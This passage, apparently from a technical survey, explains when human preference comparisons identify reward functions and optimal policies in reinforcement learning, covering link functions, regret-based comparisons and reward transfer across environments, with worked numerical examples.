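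Other mistakes cannot be detected from the data. Suppose again that $b = 0.3$, but a loss is easy to recognise while a win looks much like a safe run. The person is then more reliable when comparing the safe run with the loss ($\beta = 4$) than when comparing the win with the safe run ($\beta \approx 1.14$). For the win against the loss, $\beta$ is still 2. The person prefers the safe run to the loss 76.9% of the time, the win to the safe run 69.0% of the time, and the win to the loss 88.1% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 2$ throughout and $b = 0.6$ gives exactly the same frequencies. The algorithm therefore fits the data perfectly but chooses the safe action over a risky action that wins half the time, which lowers the expected reward by 0.2 per episode.

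Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify if the formula is unknown, even when there are only two candidates (their Lemma 2). They call the formula the link function: it takes a difference in return and gives the probability of a preference. In their example, a person prefers the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these frequencies if the middle outcome is 62% of the way from worst to best. A second curve, which rises in a straight line up to a difference of 0.3 and then about half as steeply, fits them if it is 60% of the way. A gamble that gives the best outcome 61% of the time and the worst otherwise is therefore worse than the middle outcome under the first curve and better under the second. (The published proof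 gives the two probabilities the wrong way round, which makes the middle outcome better in both cases.)

The wrong choice does very little harm in this example, but the ambiguity is much larger if the link function could be any increasing curve. The middle outcome could then lie anywhere between 50% and 100% and still fit the three frequencies, because we can always draw an increasing curve through the three points.

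Even without a formula for the link function, the frequencies show which of two gaps is larger, as long as a larger gap always produces a higher frequency. If the person prefers the safe run to the loss more often than the win to the safe run, $b$ must be above ½. The safe action is then better when the risky action wins exactly half the time. For other odds, the algorithm needs more information about the link function.

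### Turning preferences into rewards

When the link function is known, Wang and colleagues' program can convert preferences into numerical rewards and pass them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

1. Run a random policy once and keep the result as a reference run.
2. When the learning algorithm needs the return of a new run, look at all the reward functions that still fit the answers so far. If they nearly agree on the difference in return between the new run and the reference, report that difference without asking anyone.
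3. Otherwise, have a person compare the two runs many times. Find the difference in return that would produce the observed frequency, report it, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

Measuring returns from a fixed reference shifts them all by the same constant, which doesn't change the best policy. Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues shows that a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in rewards needs no more runs than it would with the true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function could be and doesn't grow with the number of runs.

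For comparisons of single steps in a task with finitely many states and actions, the number of questions is on the order of

$$\frac{H^2\,|S|^2\,|A|^2}{\alpha^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss, with rewards of at most 1 per step, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the highest possible return), this gives about 16 million.

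The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be positive over the whole range of possible differences, because different differences produce the same frequency wherever the link function is flat. The Bradley-Terry curve with $\beta = 1$ is never completely flat, but its slope falls from 0.25 at a difference of 0 to about 0.2 at 1 and 0.000045 at 10. The bound contains $1/\alpha^2$, and extending the range of differences from 1 to 10 multiplies that term by about 19 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could use the slope near the differences that matter.

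Noiseless comparisons violate the condition because their link function jumps from 0 to 1 at a difference of 0 and is flat everywhere else. Wang and colleagues use their version of the safe-or-risky choice to show that the condition can't simply be dropped (Lemma 3).

### A Bradley-Terry model that isn't enough

Even a known error formula doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues extend their impossibility result for language models to a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores (their Theorem 3.4). If answers $i$ and $j$ to a query have utilities $u_i$ and $u_j$, the person prefers $i$ with probability

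$$\frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}.$$

Skalse and colleagues use a formula with $e^{\beta G}$ in place of $u$. With these exponential scores, the frequencies determine the difference between two utilities, whereas with linear scores they determine the ratio.

In Zhao and colleagues' setting, a person only compares answers to the same query. With exponential scores, this leaves an unknown constant for each query, which doesn't matter because it changes the value of every model by the same amount. With linear scores, it leaves an unknown scale for each query. The scale determines how much the query counts, which matters when the model has to treat several queries alike.

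For example, suppose a model can't distinguish two queries and must use the same strategy, X or Y, for both. On the first query the person prefers X 90% of the time, and on the second they prefer Y 90% of the time. Both of these tables fit:

| | X, query 1 | Y, query 1 | X, query 2 | Y, query 2 | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query matters more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | X, by 0.91 to 0.19 |
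| Second query matters more | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Y, by 0.91 to 0.19 |

Comparing answers across queries would distinguish the two cases. The person would prefer X's answer to query 1 over Y's answer to query 2 in 91% of trials in the first case and 9% in the second.

Theorem 3.4 shows that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some objective makes the trained model worse than the best achievable one by a factor of at least order $|\mathcal S_0|$, the number of ways of answering that the model has learned. The corresponding factor for noiseless rankings was only the square root of this number, although rankings contain less information. The factors differ because the theorem for rankings holds even when the utilities for each query add up to 1, so that every query matters to some extent. Theorem 3.4 drops this restriction, and its proof uses utilities that are almost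 zero for most queries.

The proof otherwise resembles the earlier one. With 100 strategies, it can now use 100 groups of queries instead of 10, where each group has its own favourite strategy. The trained model then uses the neglected favourite at most 1% of the time, and the best achievable model does about 100 times as well as the trained model.

The theorem doesn't contradict Theorem 3.9 because, like the earlier one, it doesn't apply to an agent that can act differently in every state. Linear scores also cause no problem in the safe-or-risky example. The person prefers the win to the safe run with probability $1/(1+b)$, which is 77% for $b = 0.3$ and 59% for $b = 0.7$, so the frequency of this preference identifies $b$.

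Zhao and colleagues also doubt that developers can rely on any such formula in practice. They call Bradley-Terry noise models mostly unverifiable and think annotators' mistakes are unlikely to reveal the value of reasoning habits such as backtracking.

### What recent algorithms assume about errors

Algorithms from 2025 and 2026 differ in how they treat errors. Lazzati and Metelli's strict constraints on the reward amount to assuming no errors. Yu's method has no formula for the probability of an error, so it can't infer the size of a gap from how often mistakes occur. The guarantees in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* depend on how the probabilities of different answers relate to the reward.

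To fit a reward model to people's choices by maximum likelihood, language model developers need a formula for the probability of each choice. According to Zhao and colleagues, the favourable theoretical results for this approach assume the Bradley-Terry model with exponential scores. A reward model trained this way can predict choices very well and still misjudge the gaps between outcomes, as in the example where a loss was unusually easy to recognise.

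### Comparisons by regret

The person can also compare steps by regret, the shortfall of an action from optimal play:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V_\star(s) - Q_\star(s,a).$$

An optimal action has zero regret, and every other action has positive regret. Noiseless comparisons of single steps by regret are therefore enough to find an optimal policy in any fixed environment. In each state, the algorithm uses these comparisons to find the action with the lowest regret, which is optimal.

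The sufficiency test gives the same result. Every state has at least one optimal action, so all the optimal actions in the environment tie for first place in the ranking of steps. If two reward functions produce the same ranking, they share the same first-place steps and therefore the same optimal policies.

Regret doesn't depend on which random outcome occurred. In the safe-or-risky example, the safe run has more regret than either risky run when $b = 0.3$, and less when $b = 0.7$, so comparisons by regret distinguish the two cases.

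The algorithm needs at most $|S|(|A| - 1)$ comparisons, about as many as a single round of policy iteration. It needs no further rounds because the person already assumes optimal play afterward.

Knox and colleagues prove a more general result for fragments of any fixed length (their Theorem 3.1). The person may make mistakes, as long as they choose the lower-regret fragment more than half the time and are equally likely to choose either when the regrets are equal. The algorithm doesn't need to know the link function, or even the discount. A majority vote on each pair is enough to find the fragments with the lowest regret. These are exactly the fragments in which every action is optimal, and every optimal action appears in at least one of them.

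The guarantee depends on the person ignoring luck completely. Knox and colleagues also define a simpler form of regret, which is the starting state's value minus the sum of the rewards received and the final state's value. The two forms agree when every action has a deterministic outcome. When outcomes are random, luck affects the simpler form. It ranks the win above the safe run and the safe run above the loss for every $b$ between 0 and 1, so it has the same weakness as comparing returns.

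### Do people judge by regret?

Regret often matches intuition better than return. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and a person sees two fragments of two steps each. In one the agent walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away. Both have a return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They judged a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. An ordinary road cell gave a reward of −1 and a brick one gave −2. A coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1.

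The participants first learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers and any participants who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these preferences better than the return model, and rewards learned with it led to better policies. The researchers collected the preferences in two stages and chose the pairs for the second stage to help the return model. Without the second-stage preferences, the return model led to policies that did worse than choosing actions at random.

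The study is good evidence that people consider where a fragment leads as well as what it earns. It provides much less evidence about whether they disregard luck, because every action in the delivery task had only one possible outcome. People who judged by the simpler form of regret would therefore have given the same answers as people who disregarded luck. The sufficiency result for random outcomes requires people who disregard luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they do.

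### Mistaking regret for return

Many algorithms assume that people compare returns. If people compare regret instead, these algorithms learn the advantages of actions and treat them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake is harmless if the algorithms learn the advantages exactly.

The highest advantage in every state is 0, so with advantages as rewards, no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy that always takes an optimal action collects exactly 0. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, whatever the discount.

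Estimated advantages are riskier to use as rewards. If the person compares only fragments of equal length, adding 0.1 to every estimate doesn't change the predicted frequencies, so the data can't rule out such a shift. An agent that treats the shifted estimates as rewards, without a discount, could earn 0.1 per step by repeating a loop of optimal-looking actions and never finishing the task. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on how much the agent can collect in such loops. Taking the action with the highest estimate in each state avoids the problem, since adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which is highest. It also removes the need to compute a policy from rewards, though the estimates apply only to the environment in which people judged the actions.

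### Must the person already know how to act?

To compare regret correctly, a person must know how good each action is when followed by optimal play. Someone who knows this for every state could write down the optimal policy without any algorithm. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that people often lack this knowledge, and that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions people can't make well themselves.

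A person's false belief about the environment can also lead the algorithm to infer the wrong goal. Let $b = 0.45$, and suppose the person believes that the risky action wins only 40% of the time, when it wins half the time. They consider the safe action optimal and say so. An algorithm that uses the true odds infers that $b$ is above ½ and chooses the safe action, which lowers the expected return by 0.05 per episode. More comparisons won't correct this, because the person's mistake isn't random.

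Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is weaker where people have less expertise. They compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate optimal or nearly optimal behaviour. They designed the delivery task so that bad behaviour would be easy to spot but the best route hard to work out from most positions. The regret model still predicted people's answers better than the return model, so people don't have to judge regret perfectly for the model to be useful. But the participants had been taught how the van moved, so the study didn't test the effect of false beliefs.

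Marklund and Van Roy propose a different model of what people compare. In their bootstrapped return, the score of a fragment is the sum of its rewards plus the value that the person places on its final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The value $V$ represents what the person expects to happen afterwards, and it doesn't have to be accurate. The algorithm learns $r$ and $V$ separately, then discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and the true transition probabilities.

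In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer a fragment in which it moves left. An algorithm that is given the true map and interprets this preference as a comparison by regret infers that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge. With the bootstrapped return, the algorithm can attribute the preference to a high $V$ at the left edge and still learn that only the treasure has a high reward. Similarly, a chess player who only wants to win may prefer positions in which the opponent has lost the queen.

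Marklund and Van Roy's Theorem 1 assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries, and that the person compares fragments by imagining how each would continue. It also assumes that the state in which a fragment ends has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in the imagined future. Under these assumptions, some pair of $r$ and $V$ fits the person's comparisons of fragments, and in every pair that fits, $r$ represents their preferences over lotteries.

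The noiseless comparisons in the theorem can determine preferences over lotteries because the person compares sequences of any length, without a discount, including sequences that the environment can't produce. For example, 10,000 safe payments are worth $10{,}000\,(b - \tfrac12)$ more than 5,000 wins and 5,000 losses. If $b$ isn't exactly ½, a long enough sequence makes this difference larger than any difference in the values of the final states. The original one-decision task ends after a single payment, so it allows no such sequences. If the person can compare only its three complete runs and places the same value on every end state, the answers are again the same for $b = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$.

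An algorithm that assumes people judge by bootstrapped return can also recover a suitable reward in some cases where they judge differently. If they compare returns, it can do so with $V$ set to 0. If they compare regret, it does so provided that they and the algorithm both have correct and consistent beliefs about the environment. But if people judge by bootstrapped return, an algorithm that assumes return or regret will in general learn the wrong reward. Marklund and Van Roy report that in simulations, their method recovered the reward efficiently even when the simulated person had false beliefs about the environment.

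## Using the comparisons in a changed environment

Developers often collect feedback in one environment and need a policy for another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that must then drive on city streets. A developer might likewise ask people to compare runs of a simulated robot and then use the answers to control a real one.

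The sufficiency test still works for this task, but its two functions refer to different environments. The feedback $f(R)$ contains the answers a person gives under the old transition probabilities $\tau_1$, and $g(R)$ is the set of optimal policies under the new ones, $\tau_2$. The algorithm takes both sets of probabilities as input, and the reward and discount stay the same.

Suppose a task has a single decision. An uncertain action ends the task in one of two states, each with probability ½, and a certain action always gives a reward of 1.4. Here are three possible reward functions for the uncertain action:

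| Rewards in the two end states | Average at 50–50 | Average at 90–10 | Best action at 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Certain |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1.8 | Uncertain |
| 1.5 and 0 | 0.75 | 1.35 | Certain |

In the first two rows, the uncertain action is worth 1 on average when the probabilities are 50–50. Each policy's expected return is therefore the same under both reward functions, and the certain action is best. When the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the certain action is still best in the first row, but the uncertain action is best in the second. So even if a person compared every pair of policies in the old environment, the algorithm couldn't determine which action is best in the new one.

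### How much the old averages can hide

The two reward functions differ by a successor redistribution, which keeps each action's average reward the same under the old next-state probabilities. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that these averages can become anything where the probabilities have changed. For any numbers assigned to the affected state-action pairs, some such redistribution makes those numbers the average rewards under the new probabilities.

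To see why, let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards in the two end states, and let $L$ be the number we want. We need

$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y = 1, \qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = L.$$

The solution is $x = (L - 0.2)/0.8$ and $y = 2 - x$. For $L = 100$, the rewards are 124.75 and −122.75. They average 1 under the old probabilities and 100 under the new ones. The two equations have a solution for any two different distributions, because different distributions are never multiples of each other.

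Skalse and colleagues conclude that any feedback an algorithm could compute from the $Q$-function, including demonstrations by an optimal expert, is too ambiguous to guarantee good behaviour in a different environment. They give the example of robots trained in simulation, where the dynamics differ slightly from the real ones.

For slight differences, though, the theorem needs enormous rewards. If the probabilities change only from 50–50 to 51–49, an average of 100 requires rewards of 4,951 and −4,949. A developer who knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 2 can conclude that the new average is between 0.98 and 1.02, so the certain action is still best. In general, if an action's possible rewards span a range of $\Delta$ and the change shifts a share $d$ of the probability from some next states to others, the average reward changes by at most $d\,\Delta$. (Over many steps these changes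 can add up.)

With 90–10 probabilities, the same limits on the rewards allow averages from 0.2 to 1.8, a range too wide to settle the choice. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule also covers planning under new probabilities. Here, following it means taking the uncertain action a quarter of the time, which limits the loss to 0.3.

### Rewards that depend only on the state and the action

Theorem 4.2 relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the uncertain action earns the same reward in either end state, so changing the odds doesn't affect its value.

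The odds can still matter because of what happens later. Suppose "stop" gives 1.2 and ends the task, while "try" leads to a second state with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the task. The only action in the second state is "collect", which also ends the task. With a discount of 0.9, trying returns on average

$$r_{\text{try}} + 0.9\,p\,r_{\text{collect}}.$$

Two reward functions agree at $p = 0.5$ but not at $p = 0.9$:

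| Reward for trying | Reward for collecting | Return of trying at 50% | Return of trying at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At 50%, stopping is better under both reward functions, and the policy order is the same. At 90%, trying is better under the first and stopping is better under the second.

Potential shaping, with a potential of 2 in the second state, followed by a redistribution, turns the first reward function into the second. Shaping lowers the reward for collecting by 2 and adds 1.8 to the reward for a successful try, but nothing to the reward for a failed one. The redistribution replaces 1.8 and 0 with their average of 0.9, so that the reward again depends only on the state and the action. But 0.9 is the correct average only when the chance of success is 50%.

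In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues write that redistribution vanishes for rewards of this kind and that only some potential shaping remains. This holds for each change separately, but the example shows that a combination of the two can remain.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who values variety as well as reward, and who therefore takes every action some of the time but better actions more often. For any such policy, we can choose the value of each state freely, and exactly one reward on states and actions fits both the policy and these values (their Theorem 1). The policy therefore determines the reward except for one free number per state.

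### Which comparisons carry over

Preferences over lotteries and Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs carry over to a new environment much better. They determine the reward function up to potential shaping, changes to unreachable transitions and, for lotteries, positive scaling. Shaping and scaling preserve the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The feedback is therefore enough to compute optimal policies in the new environment as long as every transition that can occur there could also occur in the old one.

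In the second row of the first table, a person who compares lotteries reveals that the certain reward of 1.4 is 70% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. The uncertain action is therefore better whenever it leads to the best outcome more than 70% of the time. In the third row the threshold is about 93%, so the certain action is still better when the uncertain one leads to the best outcome 90% of the time.

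The condition on transitions matters in practice. If a delivery robot has only driven on dry roads, none of its runs includes a skid, and the comparisons don't show how bad a skid would be. Skalse and colleagues note that when the two environments have very different reachable states, what the algorithm learns about the new states depends mostly on its inductive bias. Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments cover states that no old run could reach, because fragments can begin there. They determine the reward of every possible step, so the new environment may also start in a different state.

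The discount has to stay the same too. A run with rewards of 1 and 3 returns 3.7 at a discount of 0.9, and so does a shaped version with rewards of 10 and −7. At a discount of 0.5, the two versions return 2.5 and 6.5. An alternative with a certain reward of 5 is then better than the run under the original rewards but worse under the shaped ones.

The trajectory order depends only on which trajectories are possible, not on the transition probabilities. It therefore stays the same when those probabilities change, but it may no longer be enough to determine an optimal policy. For example, the second and third rows of the first table have the same order of the three trajectories but different best actions at 90–10.

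An order that is enough in the old environment can also be insufficient in the new one. In the old environment, action A led to a win, a middling result or a loss with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and action B with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A was more likely to lead to a win and less likely to lead to a loss, so the algorithm could choose it from the order alone. If B's probabilities change to 40%, 55% and 5%, A still wins more often, but B loses less often. With returns of 1, $b$ and 0, B is now better if $b$ is above 0.4, and the algorithm can't determine $b$ from the order. By contrast, the endless version of the safe-or-risky choice allows enough different runs to determine $b$ when the discount is at least one third, so the algorithm can then plan for any odds.

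In a deterministic environment, each action in each state leads to a single next state. Any change to the environment therefore makes some action in some state lead to a different next state, and no old run contains that transition.

Suppose a red train goes to the coast and a blue train to the mountains, and two passengers both prefer the red train's trip. One wants to see the coast, and the other cares most about the red train's comfortable seats. If the trains swap destinations, the first passenger should take the blue train and the second should stay with the red one, so their original preference doesn't determine which train is best after the swap. This problem arises even if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because each train always went to the same destination before the swap.

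The developer can avoid the problem by asking about hypothetical trajectories, such as a trip to the mountains on the red train, because people can have an opinion about a trip they haven't seen. If the new environment is deterministic and the person can compare all its trajectories in advance, the trajectory order is enough to compute an optimal policy. If the new environment is random, the person has to compare hypothetical policies or lotteries.

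### Advantages as rewards in a new environment

Comparisons by regret are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the person makes them, but they don't carry over to an environment with different transition probabilities. An action's regret includes an average over its possible next states, weighted by the old probabilities. In the first two rows of the first table, the uncertain action has a regret of 0.4 when the probabilities are 50–50. When they change to 90–10, its regret stays at 0.4 in the first row but falls to 0 in the second.

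Knox and colleagues showed that exact advantages can serve as rewards without changing the optimal policies. But their argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an agent that uses the old advantages as rewards repeats the old policy in every environment. In the first table, the advantages are 0 for the certain action and −0.4 for the uncertain one, so the agent still chooses the certain action at 90–10, even if the end states give 2 and 0.

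Knox and colleagues found that, in the old environment, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward, because an action's advantage immediately shows whether that action is best. But for the same reason, the advantages depend on the environment in which they were learned.

Loops can cause further problems when the advantages are estimated. As before, an agent that treats the estimates as rewards never finishes the task if the estimates around some loop add up to more than zero. If they add up to less than zero around every loop, the agent always finishes, even when finishing isn't optimal. Knox and colleagues used these two cases to predict when such an agent would do better or worse than one that takes the action with the highest estimate.

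The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks, and the prediction held in 73 of those 75. Including steps in which a finished task stays finished, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem by bringing the highest estimate in each state closer to 0. However, the researchers tested the estimates in the same environments where they had generated the preferences. A new environment can have loops that the old one didn't, so an error that was harmless before can make the agent go round in circles.

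Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a reward function for conversational language models. One reason they give for learning a reward function is that it could generalise better when the dynamics change. But if all the comparisons come from one environment, many reward functions produce the same regrets, and those reward functions can have different optimal policies in the new environment. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return addresses part of this problem, because the algorithm discards the person's expectations about the future and plans with only the rewards.

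### Combining two kinds of feedback

One remedy is to combine two kinds of feedback. By Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues, if neither kind can be computed from the other, using both leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone. Since the second kind can't be computed from the first, some change to the reward leaves the first kind the same but alters the second. The first kind alone can't detect this change, but the combination can.

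The trajectory order and the policy order are such a pair. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose the person ranks the win above the safe run and the safe run above the loss, and also prefers the safe policy to the risky one when the risky action wins half the time. On a scale from 0 for the loss to 1 for the win, the safe reward $b$ must be above ½. If the chance of winning then falls to 40%, the safe action is still optimal.

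Neither kind of feedback would have been enough alone. The trajectory order is consistent with $b = 0.3$, which makes the risky action better after the change. The policy order is consistent with the "loss" giving 1, the "win" giving 0 and the safe action giving 0.55, in which case the risky action would be worth 0.6 after the change.

The theorem guarantees less ambiguity, but it doesn't guarantee enough information for a particular task. If the chance of winning rises to 90% instead, the risky action is better for $b = 0.6$ and the safe one is better for $b = 0.95$. Both values fit all the answers. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback have similar gaps when they come from one environment, and suggest collecting data in several environments.

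### Comparisons from several environments

Suppose the risky action wins with probability $q$. A person's choice between the safe and risky policies then shows whether $b$ is above or below $q$, so a developer who can change $q$ can find $b$ by repeated halving, as with lotteries. The person only has to compare policies, because changing the environment changes the odds.

For the uncertain action in the first table, the algorithm has to find two rewards, $x$ and $y$. Suppose there is also an action that always gives 0. At 50–50, the person is indifferent between the uncertain action and a policy that takes the action worth 1.4 with probability 5/7 and the action worth 0 otherwise. The uncertain action is therefore worth 1. At 90–10, the person is indifferent between the action worth 1.4 and a policy that takes the uncertain action with probability 7/9 and the action worth 0 otherwise, so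 the uncertain action is now worth 1.8. This gives two equations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only solution is $x = 2$ and $y = 0$. Two different distributions over two next states always determine both rewards, because neither row of the matrix is a multiple of the other. The two certain actions also matter because they put the answers from the two environments on a common scale.

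With $n$ possible next states, the algorithm needs $n$ environments whose distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the developer already knows the new environment, its distribution only has to be a weighted sum of the old ones, and the weights may be negative.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in one environment and 30%, 50% and 20% in another. The algorithm can then compute the action's average reward for probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, which is the midpoint, and for 80%, 0% and 20%, by taking 2.5 times the first average minus 1.5 times the second. It can't do so for 40%, 30% and 30%, because the third state had the same probability in both old environments.

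The environments should also differ substantially. With 50–50 and 51–49, the average at 90–10 is 40 times the second average minus 39 times the first. If each average is off by 0.01, the result can be off by as much as 0.79. With exact answers, the algorithm can make the errors arbitrarily small by asking more questions, but it needs far more precise averages when the environments are nearly identical.

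Rewards that depend only on the state and the action lead to similar equations. In the task with "try" and "collect", trying is worth 0.9 when it succeeds half the time and 1.62 when it succeeds 90% of the time:

$$r_{\text{try}} + 0.45\,r_{\text{collect}} = 0.9, \qquad r_{\text{try}} + 0.81\,r_{\text{collect}} = 1.62.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that collecting gives 2, so trying itself gives 0.

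### What experts in several environments reveal

Demonstrations lead to the same kind of equations. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) and Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) showed that experts' demonstrations in several suitably chosen environments determine a reward on states up to its scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues study experts who value variety, and prove that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine a reward on states and actions up to a constant (Theorem 2).

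Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $\gamma_i$ the discount there. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

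$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The unknowns are the $2|S|$ values of the states in both environments. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change an expert's behaviour, so one of these values always remains undetermined. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always $2|S| - 1 = 35$, as the theorem requires.

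These results are relevant to comparisons because a policy of this kind contains nearly the same information as the policy order. Neither determines potential shaping or successor redistribution, and the policy order doesn't determine the scale either. With two environments, the policy orders could allow a different scale in each. But if the rank condition holds and the agent has at least two actions, a short calculation shows that this can happen only when the reward is the sum of two parts, one that makes all policies equally good in the first environment and one that does so in the second. For any other reward, the two policy orders determine the reward up to scale and a constant.

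The rank condition is usually stronger than necessary for finding an optimal policy. In the task with "try" and "collect", counting the end as a third state, the matrix for success rates of 50% and 90% has a rank of 4 instead of 5. The rank is lower because adding 5 to the rewards of both actions in the first state changes no decision, so no expert's choices can reveal it. This addition also doesn't change the optimal policy in an environment with a third success rate. Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues shows that the experts' choices suffice to find an optimal policy in the third environment exactly when an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward, which is true in this example.

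Some tasks never satisfy the rank condition. If part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, no number of experts can determine the reward, even up to a constant (Corollary 6). The experts might enjoy sunny days, but they can't influence the weather, so that preference never affects what they do.

Experts' behavior can be enough to find an optimal policy in a new environment even when it doesn't determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid with 400 states in which wind pushes the agent around. Four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, were enough to find an optimal policy for any other pattern, and adding more experts didn't help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was only 552, below the 799 required to determine the reward, but the learned reward still led to an optimal policy in a third, much more volatile market. When they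 assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, two experts determined it exactly.

Even when the rank condition holds, small errors in the experts' behavior can lead to a large loss. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has an effect, which can be arbitrarily small. These environments satisfy the rank condition, but if the experts are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can lead to a loss of about 4.81 in a third environment, where the true reward is at most 1 per step.

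### Choosing the environments

Experts' time is usually more expensive than changing a simulator or moving objects around a laboratory. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the algorithm choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. The algorithm first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter in at least one environment.

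After $n$ rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments is on the order of $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some loss may remain however large $n$ is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the algorithm is given how strongly the expert favours better actions. The same idea could guide the choice of environments for comparisons, but the guarantee would need a new proof.

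If feedback is available from only one environment, the algorithm needs an assumption to replace the missing information. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which selects a single reward function from all those that explain the expert's behaviour. They then estimate this reward and the best policy for the new environment together, which reduces the effect of errors in the reward estimate. They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment.

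Their guarantees compare the learned policy with the best policy for the selected reward, so the policy can be poor if the assumption used to select that reward is wrong. In the task with "try" and "collect", a developer might set the average reward in the second state to 0. Comparisons or demonstrations at a 50% success rate would then lead to a reward of 0.9 for trying, compared with 1.2 for stopping. The agent would still stop after the success rate rises to 90%. If collecting is worth 2, the agent loses 0.42 by stopping, and better estimates wouldn't correct the mistake.

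### When no single reward fits

All of these methods assume that one reward function explains the person's judgments in every environment. Abel and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail even when each environment has its own suitable Markov reward. They keep the task the same in every environment, but the conflict is easier to see when the desired action depends on the environment.

Suppose a machine can either award a prize by a random draw between two people or split it equally. The organisers want a draw only if both people have the same chance, so they prefer the draw when the odds are 50–50 and splitting when they are 90–10 or 10–90. For each of these three environments, there is a reward function that fits the organisers' preference. But the expected reward of the fair draw is halfway between the expected rewards of the two unfair ones. If splitting has a higher expected reward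 than both unfair draws, it also has a higher expected reward than the fair one, so no single reward function fits all three environments.

The linear program for preferences between policies can detect such conflicts because it can include comparisons from several environments at once. If no reward function satisfies them all, either the person doesn't judge policies by expected return or the state leaves out something they care about.

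In the prize example, the designer could add whether the draw is fair to the state. One reward function could then fit all three environments, because fair and unfair draws would have separate rewards. But the designer could no longer learn anything about unfair draws from comparisons of fair ones, so the person would have to judge both.
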